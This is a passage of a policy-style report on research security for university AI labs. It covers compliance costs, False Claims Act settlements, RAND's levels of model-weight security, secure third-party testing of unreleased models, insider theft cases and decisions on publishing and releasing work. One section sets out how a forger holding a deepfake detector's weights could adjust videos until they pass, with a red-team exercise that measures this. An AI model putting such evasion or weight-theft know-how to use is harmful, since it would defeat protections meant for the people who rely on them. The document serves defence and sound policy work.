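When the Pentagon issued the main rule for the scheme in 2024, it estimated that outside certification at Level 2 would cost a larger organisation about $118,000 every three years. The estimate excluded the likely larger cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors already had to meet them. Suppose an enclave needs two staff at $150,000 a year each, and $200,000 a year for software, storage and modest computing. Adding one year's share of the certification cost brings the total to about $540,000 a year. Ten projects sharing the enclave would each pay $54,000 a year, but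 three would each pay $180,000, which could be more than a small contract brings in.

An enclave for AI work costs more because it needs its own advanced processors. A server with eight of them can cost $300,000 or more, and other groups cannot easily use it when the enclave is idle. A university with one or two such projects may do better to rent space in a compliant commercial cloud or another university's enclave. It may also decline the contract.

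### The Penn State and Georgia Tech settlements

Both universities paid to settle claims under the False Claims Act that they had not met the cybersecurity terms of their contracts. In October 2024 Penn State agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle claims involving 15 contracts and subcontracts with the Pentagon and NASA. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2023 the university failed to put required protections in place, did not properly carry out its plans to fix the gaps and gave misleading dates for doing so. It also alleged that Penn State used a cloud provider that did not meet the Pentagon's requirements. A former chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory brought the original lawsuit.

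The Georgia Tech case concerned a cybersecurity lab with Air Force and Pentagon research contracts. The government alleged that the lab had no security plan until 2020 and ran no antivirus software on its computers until December 2021, because the professor in charge objected to it. Georgia Tech had also reported a good security score, 98 out of a possible 110. Contractors lose one, three or five points for each requirement they do not meet. The government alleged that the score was for a campus-wide system that did not exist, not for the computers the lab used. The university's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 in September 2025.

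Neither university admitted liability, and the government did not have to show that anyone had stolen anything. Georgia Tech had argued that its work was open research that needed no such protection, and that no information had leaked. The settlement left that argument undecided, which is a good reason to establish whether a project counts as open research before it starts. In both cases the people who sued had worked in the universities' technology or security teams. A university that ignores warnings from its staff may have to answer the same complaints in court.

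### RAND's levels and the work since 2024

A lab can meet a government standard without knowing which attackers its protections would stop. RAND researchers tried to work this out for AI companies in a 2024 report. They consulted about 30 experts, listed 38 ways someone might steal model weights, and set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. The last column below applies these levels to universities.

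| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Could a university reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software updates, access logs, a second proof of identity | Yes, across the campus |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside testing | Yes, in a well-run lab or cluster |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | NIST SP 800-171, software that lets people use weights without copying them | Partly, in an enclave |
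| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security | Not realistically |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, eight independent layers | No |

RAND presented these lists as a rough guide rather than a standard. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more as the levels rose, and RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5. The experts were also thinking of weights that take up terabytes, which are easier to keep in one place than a university's smaller models.

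Thiergart and colleagues have since tried to work out what level 5 would take. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They hope AI companies can be ready by 2028 or 2029. Under their draft, companies would keep the weights in enclaves with no outside network connection, in buildings like those used for secret intelligence work. They are unsure whether a private company could vet its staff well enough without government help.

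Confidential computing could be more useful for universities. The hardware protects data while a program is using it, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. This would help with the weakness of shared clusters. RAND's experts strongly supported it in 2024 but thought it was not ready for everyday use. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and leaders ranked it fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial AI chips in 2026, including weak protection against someone with physical access.

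The most cost-effective priorities in Gekker and colleagues' study were less technical. A shared library of trusted tools and guidance came first, standards for expert attack testing second, and plans for responding to incidents third. A university could use the library and the response plans without a large security team. However, three of the study's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells expert attack testing.

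In the talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online commentary, puts them at about level 3. These are outsiders' estimates, but they make it hard to believe that a university could do better.

A sensible aim is level 2 for the whole lab and as much of level 3 as possible for restricted and controlled projects. Level 2 would probably have stopped much of the Iranian campaign of fake login pages, because a stolen password is not enough without the hardware security key, which responds only to the genuine website. Level 2 was not designed to stop insiders. That requires the separate measures that come with level 3, including some monitoring. These measures would not stop a capable state that made the lab a priority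 and kept trying, so a university should avoid holding anything that would justify such an effort.

### Testing a company's unreleased model

An AI company's unreleased model is the thing in a university lab most likely to attract that kind of attacker. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the RUSI study of outside testing mentioned earlier, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The study, which Google supported, covers outside evaluators in general, including independent researchers. Its risk ratings are the experts' judgements rather than counts of incidents.

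Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access for evaluators. Black-box access only lets them send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information or the ability to fine-tune the model, and white-box access includes the weights and training data. Deeper access allows better tests, but the experts rated the risk of theft as high when evaluators can read the model's internals and medium when they can only ask questions. The medium rating reflects the risk of distillation, which is collecting a model's answers to train an imitation.

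The best-known leak began in February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. Someone soon put the weights on a public file-sharing network. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Once Meta had sent out copies, the model's security depended on every recipient protecting theirs.

A university lab testing a company's model should leave the weights on the company's computers whenever the test allows it. If researchers need to look inside the model, they can go to the company or use a remote system that does not let them export files. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of a team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This is slower, and a student who signs the agreement may be unable to use the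 work in a thesis, so the supervisor needs to check the terms first.

A lab with only black-box access to a model still needs to protect its login details and test results. An outsider could use the login details to access the model. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. Test results can reveal which safeguards fail. Hurel and colleagues rated the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results, but low for the questions and answers.

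Suppose four researchers in a university lab test a company's unreleased model for three months. The company should give each researcher a personal login that requires a hardware key and expires on the last day. The researchers should keep the test questions, answers and findings in the restricted tier, not on the shared cluster, and the contract should say when they must delete this material. Hurel and colleagues assign most of these duties to the company and the lab jointly, but make the company responsible for the technical barriers against theft. They also recommend that the company assess the lab's security before granting access, which gives the lab a reason to set up its tiers beforehand.

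To prevent distillation, they recommend that contracts forbid evaluators from logging answers in a way that would help train a copy. This could conflict with ordinary academic practice, because researchers usually save every answer so that others can check their results. Before testing starts, the lab and the company should agree on how many answers the lab may keep, for how long and who may see them. They should also agree on how quickly the lab must report a dangerous ability and when it may publish the finding.

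## Dealing with risk from people inside the lab

A lab can limit who opens a file, but the people with access can still copy it, lose it or describe it to someone else. These insiders include students, visitors and contractors as well as staff. Almost none of them will leak anything on purpose, and a research group works badly if its members suspect one another, so the lab needs controls that honest people can accept.

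### Four kinds of insider

Some insiders steal work for money, to get a better job or to help a foreign government. Ahmad Abouammo, who worked at Twitter, helped pass Saudi Arabia information that could identify and locate users of interest to its royal family. He received 42 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison*.

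An insider may copy the same files under coercion. For example, an official might visit a doctoral student's parents and suggest that the student send home the group's unpublished code. The student is a victim as well as a risk, and will be less likely to ask for help if they expect the university to punish them.

The most common kind of insider in a university is probably the careless one, such as someone who puts patient records on a laptop and leaves it on a train. A background check cannot identify these people because there is no motive to discover.

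Finally, a departing researcher may take work that feels like their own. A student who spent four years writing a tracking program will want to keep it, and the university will often agree. This becomes a problem if the same folder holds a sponsor's drone footage. Companies have taken such cases to court. Peter Kim took trade secrets from the chipmaker Broadcom before leaving and consulted them at a Chinese start-up, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Anthony Levandowski took secrets from Google's self-driving car project. The judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, the Department of Justice reported, but President Trump pardoned Levandowski in 2021.

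### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets also happened at Google. Linwei Ding, an engineer, worked on the systems that link thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. Google restricted the relevant documents to a subset of employees that included Ding. He pasted text and screenshots into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google logged file transfers, but its leak-detection software missed this route, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*.

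The uploads began in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Ding was talking to a Beijing start-up when they began, and in June 2022 it offered him a job as chief technology officer. The start-up's chairman later asked whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that what a person knew was not, once they had left. The Wire China reported the exchange from messages that prosecutors showed at trial. In 2023 Ding founded his own company in China without telling Google.

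Google had a chance to catch Ding earlier. In December 2023 its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator questioned him by video call. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case. Ding then downloaded the stolen material to his own computer and resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google received a tip about his activities in Beijing. This time its staff checked his older logs and found hundreds of files. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to China.

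A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

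The seven theft convictions remain. Prosecutors wanted nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, still above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

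The trial established that Ding copied the documents and lied about his other work, but not that anyone in China received them. His lawyers pointed out that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files, or even opened them after the upload.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, a team searching an OpenAI conference room for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI alleges that a camera OpenAI then installed filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television (*FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, The Times of Israel, 2026). Alfozan had no authority to use the room. OpenAI cut his access in stages, placed him on leave, took back his equipment and agreed the date of his dismissal with the FBI (*Saudi Engineer faces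 up to 5 Years in Jail*, Daily Pakistan, 2026). Agents arrested him on 9 October.

Early coverage treated the case as possible espionage. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative and that Alfozan had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They also said he had used an internal tool to look up OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

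By November prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse granted bail, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

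### What carries over to a university

Google's access limits did not stop Ding because he needed the documents for his job. A university has the same problem with a student who has to open a sponsor's footage to train a drone model. Someone therefore has to read the logs and look further back when a recent entry seems odd. Google's investigator asked about 66 files when Ding had already taken hundreds more. A signed promise to delete files can help prove later what a person knew, but the lab should check that the person deleted them.

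A tip exposed Ding after software had failed to detect him. In a university, colleagues are also more likely to notice that someone has a second job than staff checking logs are, because academics tend to list their posts on web pages and in conference programmes. Colleagues can report what they notice only if they know whom to tell.

Other parts of the Google case do not apply to universities, where using a company's warning signs would flag a large part of the computer science department. Ding's outside company was a strong warning sign at Google, but many professors have outside companies with their university's approval. Students routinely use personal cloud accounts and work at two in the morning.

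A university should not respond to the OpenAI case by putting cameras in seminar rooms, because most of what people say there will appear in a paper. A lab can hold its few conversations about restricted work in a locked room and ask people to leave their phones outside.

A foreign student who loses their university place over an accusation may lose both their degree and the right to stay in the country, whereas an engineer who loses a job can look for another. Universities therefore need a fairer procedure than many companies use.

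### Matching the controls to the person

To guard against theft, the lab should give access only to people who need it and require a second person to approve any copy that leaves restricted storage. A project member states which files they want, where the files will go and why, and the system makes the copy only after the second person approves. The approver should not be a student of the person asking, since few students would refuse their supervisor. The rule should cover only a few kinds of copy, because an approver who receives 30 requests a day will stop reading them.

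Two-person approval works best for large datasets and model weights. It might not have stopped Ding, because someone who can read a document can also retype it or photograph the screen.

The same rule protects people under pressure, because a student who cannot copy the footage alone can truthfully tell an official so. The student also needs somebody to talk to in confidence, such as an ombudsman or a trained adviser to international students, preferably outside the research security office and the student's own department. That person should explain at the start what they cannot keep secret, and should not demand proof, since a spoken threat to a parent leaves no evidence.

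The adviser can have the lab remove the student's access to the sensitive files on an ordinary pretext, such as a change of project, without telling the group why. If the student agrees, the adviser can also put them in touch with the police or the FBI. The university's lawyers act for the university, so the student may need an independent lawyer. Coming forward should count in the student's favour even if they have already handed something over, as with late disclosures of foreign ties.

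The best control for careless insiders is a secure server that is as easy to use as a laptop. The lab should also make it easy to admit a mistake. If a student reports a lost laptop within an hour, staff can cancel its access before anyone uses it. A student who expects punishment may spend the weekend looking for the laptop instead of reporting the loss.

An exit interview works better a month before a researcher leaves than on the last afternoon. The supervisor and the researcher go through the project folders and write down what the researcher may take, what stays and what needs a sponsor's permission. The researcher can usually take published code and the thesis, but the footage and any weights trained on it stay with the lab. A researcher who gets a clear answer about their own code has less reason to copy the whole disk just in case. The lab closes the researcher's accounts on the leaving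 date and opens new ones with narrower access if they plan to finish a paper together.

### The arithmetic of screening

A university might prefer to identify leakers before they act. Gekker and colleagues list vetting people for access to sensitive AI as a priority, but their experts did not rate it among the ten most important. The main difficulty, as in the calculation about the Pentagon's automated vetting, is that leakers are rare.

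Suppose a university has 10,000 researchers, five of whom are leaking. It uses a screen, perhaps software that looks for odd downloads and undisclosed posts, which catches 80 percent of leakers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The screen flags four leakers and about 200 other people, so only about one flagged person in 51 is a leaker, even though the screen is right about 98 percent of the time. If each case takes 20 hours to check, the university needs two people working full-time for a year.

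If the university screens only the 200 people with access to restricted work, it will raise at most about four false alarms. The number of leakers it catches will depend on how many of the leakers are in this group.

| People screened | Leakers among them | Leakers caught | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a leaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 200 | 2% |
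| 200 with restricted access | 5 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 200 with restricted access | 2 | 1.6 on average | 4 | 29% |
| 200 with restricted access | 0.1 on average | 0.08 on average | 4 | 2% |

In the last row, leakers are no more common among these 200 people than elsewhere, so a flagged person is no more likely to be a leaker than before. The university still avoids investigating nearly 200 innocent people. It will miss leakers outside the group, but they cannot open the restricted files, so they can take less.

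Even in the best case, half of the flagged people are innocent. A flag therefore justifies a quick check of the records, for example to see whether a large download was a routine backup, but not an accusation. Running the screen more often could also flag more innocent people. If the errors were independent from month to month, a monthly screen would wrongly flag more than a fifth of innocent researchers at least once in a year.

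### Why nationality is a poor filter

Most of the people flagged would still be innocent if the university narrowed the screen by citizenship instead, as some people would prefer. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 researchers come from one country and that four of the five leakers are among them. These researchers are then more than nine times as likely to leak as the others. But 2,996 of the 3,000 are innocent, and if the university applies the same screen only to this group, about 19 of every 20 people it flags will be innocent. These assumptions also favor the filter, because no university knows its leakers' nationalities in advance.

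Citizenship is also a poor guide to motive. Careless or departing researchers can be of any nationality, and a foreign intelligence service that expects a university to watch that country's citizens can recruit someone else. Access is a better criterion because only people who can reach a restricted file can copy it.

The strongest argument for extra scrutiny based on nationality is that a foreign state may be able to compel even loyal researchers to help it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. An honest researcher with parents in China may be unable to refuse a request that a Canadian colleague could ignore. Recruiters also concentrate on particular groups. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) notes that some Chinese programmes may target ethnically Chinese researchers in the United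 States, which could put them at greater risk of allegations. On this view, a university that ignores nationality overlooks a factor that the foreign state takes into account.

Some researchers are more exposed to pressure than others, but citizenship is a poor guide to which ones. A naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Ohio. Extra scrutiny can also make students feel like suspects, and a student who feels that way is unlikely to report a threat. Two-person approval limits what a coerced researcher can hand over, and the university can apply it to everyone on the project without asking about anyone's family.

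The university can still use what it knows about a particular country to offer a private briefing to everyone who travels there or has relatives there. The briefing can explain how that country's officials approach people and where to get help. The university must also check nationality when export-control law requires it for a specific item. Beyond that, a federally funded university could violate the Civil Rights Act if it singles people out by national origin.

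### What the GAO found about discrimination

In January 2026 the GAO reported on whether federal agencies guard against such discrimination when they review researchers for improper foreign influence. It checked for five safeguards at the five agencies that provide more than 94 percent of federal funding for research at universities and other outside institutions.

| Agency | Clear written process | Demographic data | Several levels of review | Staff training on discrimination | Public commitment by leaders |
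|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Department of Energy | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| NASA | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| NIH | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| NSF | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the five had assessed whether its safeguards worked, although NSF had commissioned an assessment of its pilot process. The table therefore shows which precautions exist, but not how much discrimination they prevent.

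Only NIH had data that the GAO could analyse. As in the agency's earlier figures, most of the 657 allegations up to November 2024 involved China and researchers who identified as Asian. But the share of cases that ended in a serious violation, such as an undisclosed foreign grant, did not differ significantly by race, and cases involving China were no more likely than others to end in a violation. The GAO found no indication of discrimination in the outcomes.

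This is some evidence that NIH did not pursue Asian researchers on weaker grounds, but it doesn't show whether the agency and its informants scrutinized them more closely than others. If omissions were equally common in every group's forms, checking one group more often would produce more cases against it, while the share of cases found to be violations would stay the same. NIH also did not record national origin, and the other four agencies said they had no plans to collect or use demographic data in these reviews.

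The GAO also heard that accused researchers can struggle to defend themselves. Agencies usually deal with the university, which may care more about its next grant than about one employee, and the researcher may not learn enough about the accusation to answer it. NIH lets individuals appeal without their university, but officials said nobody had done so.

NASA and NIH agreed with the GAO's call for agencies to assess their safeguards, and NSF said it would consider doing so. The Department of Energy disagreed, arguing that it had already designed its process to prevent discrimination. The Pentagon did not comment. The GAO also told NASA and NSF to write down how they reduce risks from properly disclosed ties.

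### Handling a suspicion

Suppose a log shows that a postdoc copied 60 gigabytes of a sponsor's drone footage to an outside account. The research security officer should first preserve the evidence. The technology staff stop logs from being deleted automatically and save a copy that the lab cannot edit. The officer starts a dated record of who knew what and when, and tells as few people as possible. Nobody should search the postdoc's personal phone or email without legal authority.

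Next the officer checks the records for an innocent explanation. The sponsor may have asked for the transfer, or the outside account may belong to a partner. If the records confirm such an explanation, the officer can close the case without ever treating the postdoc as a suspect.

If it does not, the lab should suspend the postdoc's access to the footage but not to email and ordinary projects. If files are still leaving, the lab has to do this immediately. Otherwise the officer should ask the university's lawyers first, because cutting access may alert someone whom investigators want to watch. OpenAI's staged approach is a reasonable model if the university can limit further losses in the meantime.

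Before anyone interviews the postdoc, the lawyers should check employment and privacy rules and any duty to notify the sponsor. The cybersecurity clause in many Pentagon contracts, for instance, allows only 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects protected information. In the interview, the postdoc should see the relevant records, have time to respond to them and be able to bring an adviser.

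The university should call the FBI promptly if it has evidence that someone deliberately took restricted work, acted for a foreign government or is about to leave with the files. Google contacted the FBI within days of finding Ding's uploads, and waiting a week would have been too long. If the footage falls under export control, the lawyers also need to decide whether to report a possible violation to the responsible agency. If the only evidence is an unexplained download or an old position missing from a form, the university should usually look into it first. It cannot stop an investigation once investigators take over, and several China Initiative prosecutions collapsed only after the academics had spent years defending themselves.

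Suppose the inquiry finds that the postdoc's supervisor approved the transfer by telephone and forgot to record it. The university should restore access that day and give the postdoc a letter stating that the allegation was unfounded. It should send the same correction to everyone who heard about the case, including any funding agency, and extend the postdoc's contract if they lost research time to the inquiry. The officer may need to keep the file for legal reasons, but should seal it so that it does not count against the postdoc the next time a log looks odd.

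## Deciding what to publish and release

Publishing a paper can reveal much of what a lab learned from a sponsor's footage, even if the lab keeps visitors from seeing the footage itself. The lab should usually publish anyway, since that is the purpose of most academic research. But it can publish a paper without releasing everything behind it, so it should decide separately whether to release each of the paper, the code, the data and the model weights.

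### The largest lawful transfer

Publication shares more AI knowledge than any visitor could take away, and it is legal because export controls generally don't cover published work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading AI conferences, accepted 5,356 papers in 2026, and anyone can download them.

Knowledge also flows in the other direction. Mainland Chinese institutions accounted for 43.7 percent of those papers and American ones for 31.9 percent, according to an analysis reported by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 in *AI研究格局巨變*. An American lab that holds back a general method may therefore gain only a few months before a lab in Beijing publishes something similar.

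A lab can retract a paper or delete a code repository, but it cannot retrieve the copies. Suppose 300 people download the weights of the wildlife tracker in the first week, and the lab then learns that a militia is using the model to follow refugees. Deleting the file would not affect the militia's copy, and anyone else who downloaded the weights could post them elsewhere. A licence that forbids military use would not prevent the militia from running the model.

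Model weights are the hardest release to take back. They give the recipient a finished capability that takes little skill to use, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the lab runs the model on its own server, it can close a user's account or fix a fault for everyone at once. A lab in doubt should start with the narrower release and set a date to reconsider, since it can release more later.

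### Four questions for each item

For each item, the lab should ask:

1. What harm could someone do with it that they could not already do with published work?
2. Who could use it? Some items need only a laptop, while others need experts, private data and many processors.
3. What would defenders gain, such as companies fixing a weakness or researchers checking the claim?
4. Would a partial release keep most of the scientific value?

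The first question matters most, because a reviewer who asks only whether misuse is possible will object to nearly everything.

| Item | What it adds | Partial releases |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea, and evidence that it works | Leave out the exact settings of a working attack, or publish after a delay |
| Code | A working version without the guesswork | Release the code that tests the model, but not the tools for attacking it |
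| Data | Examples an outsider may be unable to collect | A synthetic or anonymised sample, or access on application |
| Weights | A finished ability that needs no training | Access through the lab's server, or copies for approved groups |

The lab also has to consider the items together. If someone can rebuild the weights in a day from the released code and public data, keeping the weights private achieves very little.

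The lab should answer these questions when it plans the project, while it can still choose different data, and again before it posts anything online. A colleague from outside the project should check the answers. If that colleague thinks an item adds a serious new ability, the research security officer can help find someone who understands how it could be misused.

### A detector for manipulated video

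Suppose a lab has built a program that scores videos by how likely it is that someone has altered them. Newsrooms could use it to check footage, but forgers could use it to test their forgeries.

A forger who has a deepfake detector's code and weights can run it privately, calculate which small changes to the pixels would lower a video's score, and keep adjusting the video this way until it passes. If the detector runs only on the lab's server, the forger has to send every attempt there, so the lab can limit the number of attempts and look for a series of nearly identical videos.

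The lab can measure this difference before it decides. It asks a student to play the forger for a week with each level of access, and counts how many forgeries the detector still catches. Suppose the results are as follows:

| What the student has | Forgeries caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% |
| The paper | 88% |
| The paper and limited use of the server | 80% |
| The paper, the code and a detector retrained on public data | 74% |
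| The paper, the code and the original weights | 11% |

With these results, the lab can publish the whole paper, including the detector's error rates. It can release the code for training and testing the detector, but not the program the student wrote to evade it. The training videos show real people who agreed only to let the lab use them, so the lab releases a smaller set made with actors who consented to publication.

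The lab keeps the weights on its server and gives access to newsrooms, platforms and forensic investigators who apply. This should reach many of the people who need the detector. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in its *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* that many such tools will probably suit analysts and experts better than the public.

The restriction makes outsiders less likely to discover flaws in the detector, which might, for example, wrongly flag videos of people with darker skin. The lab should therefore let researchers run large tests on the server even if they have no forensic role.

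The decision would change if the student had been able to evade the original detector almost as well with the retrained one as with the real weights. Keeping the weights private would then delay a forger only by the time it takes to train a copy. The lab could also withhold the training code, but if forgers already have similar detectors, it should probably release everything so that defenders have the same tool.

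### The CETaS proposal

A lab that reviews its own work has an interest in a favourable answer. In its 2025 study of British AI research, the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, proposed that major AI journals and publishers standardise risk assessment before publication. The publishers would align these assessments with their existing ethics reviews, Say reported in *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*. CETaS also wanted Britain's security agencies to brief publishers on threats. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CETaS proposed university scrutiny committees to help researchers identify and reduce risks.

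A common standard would make it harder for authors to avoid scrutiny by choosing another journal. It could also stop journals from insisting on full release when an author has good reason to withhold model weights. The main difficulty is that AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences and often post it online first, so a journal's assessment may come months after the paper is public. For AI, the university committees would probably prevent more harm than the journals, because the committees can act before a paper is posted.

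### What conferences and funders require now

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest AI conferences. Its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. NeurIPS tells authors to release high-risk models with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. Authors must also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, but they can describe their code instead of releasing it, so the rules allow a partial release.

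Every author must complete a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for releasing risky data or models. Under the guidance, reprinted in *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, authors should make a "best faith effort" and may answer that the question does not apply. *ReviewGuard* gives that answer, which is reasonable for a model that helps with peer review, but the process depends heavily on authors' own judgement.

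If a reviewer flags an ethical problem, NeurIPS sends the paper to ethics reviewers. They can comment on the paper but can't reject it, although the programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases. NeurIPS allows authors to post papers online before review, so a rejection may not keep the work from the public.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) criticises the major conferences for not assessing dual-use risks systematically. It proposes a form on which authors would name foreseeable military uses of their work and the conditions under which they object to them. An army could ignore these objections, but authors would at least have to think about the uses before submitting.

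US funders mostly review the people and partners in a project before making an award, and some of them encourage openness afterwards. The National Institutes of Health requires papers from its grants to be free to read as soon as they are published. But some Pentagon contracts include clause 252.204-7000, which requires contractors to get approval before releasing unclassified information about the work, unless an exception applies, such as a written decision that the project is fundamental research.

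The EU's AI Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, but *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that ordinary publication practices can make the act's duties apply. A European lab that plans to put a model online should not assume the model is still exempt.

### Whether a flag changes the research

The best evidence on conference review comes from ICLR, which makes rejected papers and their reviews public. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found that papers with an ethics flag rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, while submissions also grew. They traced 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and compared each with a later public version.

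In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17 percent, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details or restricting access to data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

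These figures are discouraging, but they are an imperfect measure of security review. The flags also covered fairness, privacy and consent, and the sample left out both accepted papers and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Some of the 76 changes may have had other causes. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences begin ethics review before the experiments are finished.

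*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) found a similar gap in papers on AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks. Although 57 percent of the papers acknowledged the work was dual-use, only 15 percent reported specific countermeasures. Another 43 percent did not release their code, but did not say security was the reason. Some authors may therefore be more careful than their papers suggest, but others may not have tidied up their code for release.

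### NeurIPS and authors at sanctioned institutions

NeurIPS changed its rules on sanctioned institutions in 2026, then reversed most of the change within four days. Its handbook of 23 March linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers many sanctions lists, so it appeared to bar companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott on 25 March, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped funding researchers to attend.

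NeurIPS apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said the tool covered far more than the law required. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only "Specially Designated Nationals", the people and organisations on the Treasury's main sanctions list, and anyone who represents or is affiliated with them. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that this list included several Chinese technology companies. But Huawei and SenseTime are on other US lists, so the corrected rule does not exclude them.

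After the apology, CAST still refused to fund attendance, but it said researchers were free to submit and could apply to have their 2026 papers recognised, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, a Taiwanese report. In *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared for their careers.

The wider ban would have made little sense as a security measure, because it would have kept Huawei's papers out of the conference without stopping Huawei from reading everyone else's. American labs might have learned less from Chinese companies, and those companies would have lost mainly feedback and prestige.

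A lab should check its co-authors against the main sanctions list before submitting a paper. Working at a university on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list does not by itself bar a co-author from NeurIPS, but the paper may count against the American author's next Pentagon proposal.

### A sponsor's veto and a voluntary delay

A careful lab may accept a clause that lets a sponsor block publication, in order to protect the work. The results can then lose their legal status as fundamental research, even if the sponsor never uses the clause.

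A voluntary delay is different because the researchers remain free to publish. Suppose the video lab finds that its evasion program also defeats a detector that a large platform uses. The lab can decide to wait 60 days while the platform fixes the problem, then publish.

The same problem arises if the platform asks the lab to promise not to publish without its consent, because that would give the platform a veto, which could count as a restriction. The lab should instead tell the platform the publication date, consider any request for more time and make the decision itself. It should also keep a short record of the reason for the delay and the planned date.

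Withholding something permanently needs more care. If the lab decides never to release the detector's weights, the export-control director has to classify them, like any other result a lab keeps private. An ordinary video detector probably won't match any entry on an export-control list, but the lab should check before sharing the weights with a colleague abroad.

### Whether review is worth the trouble

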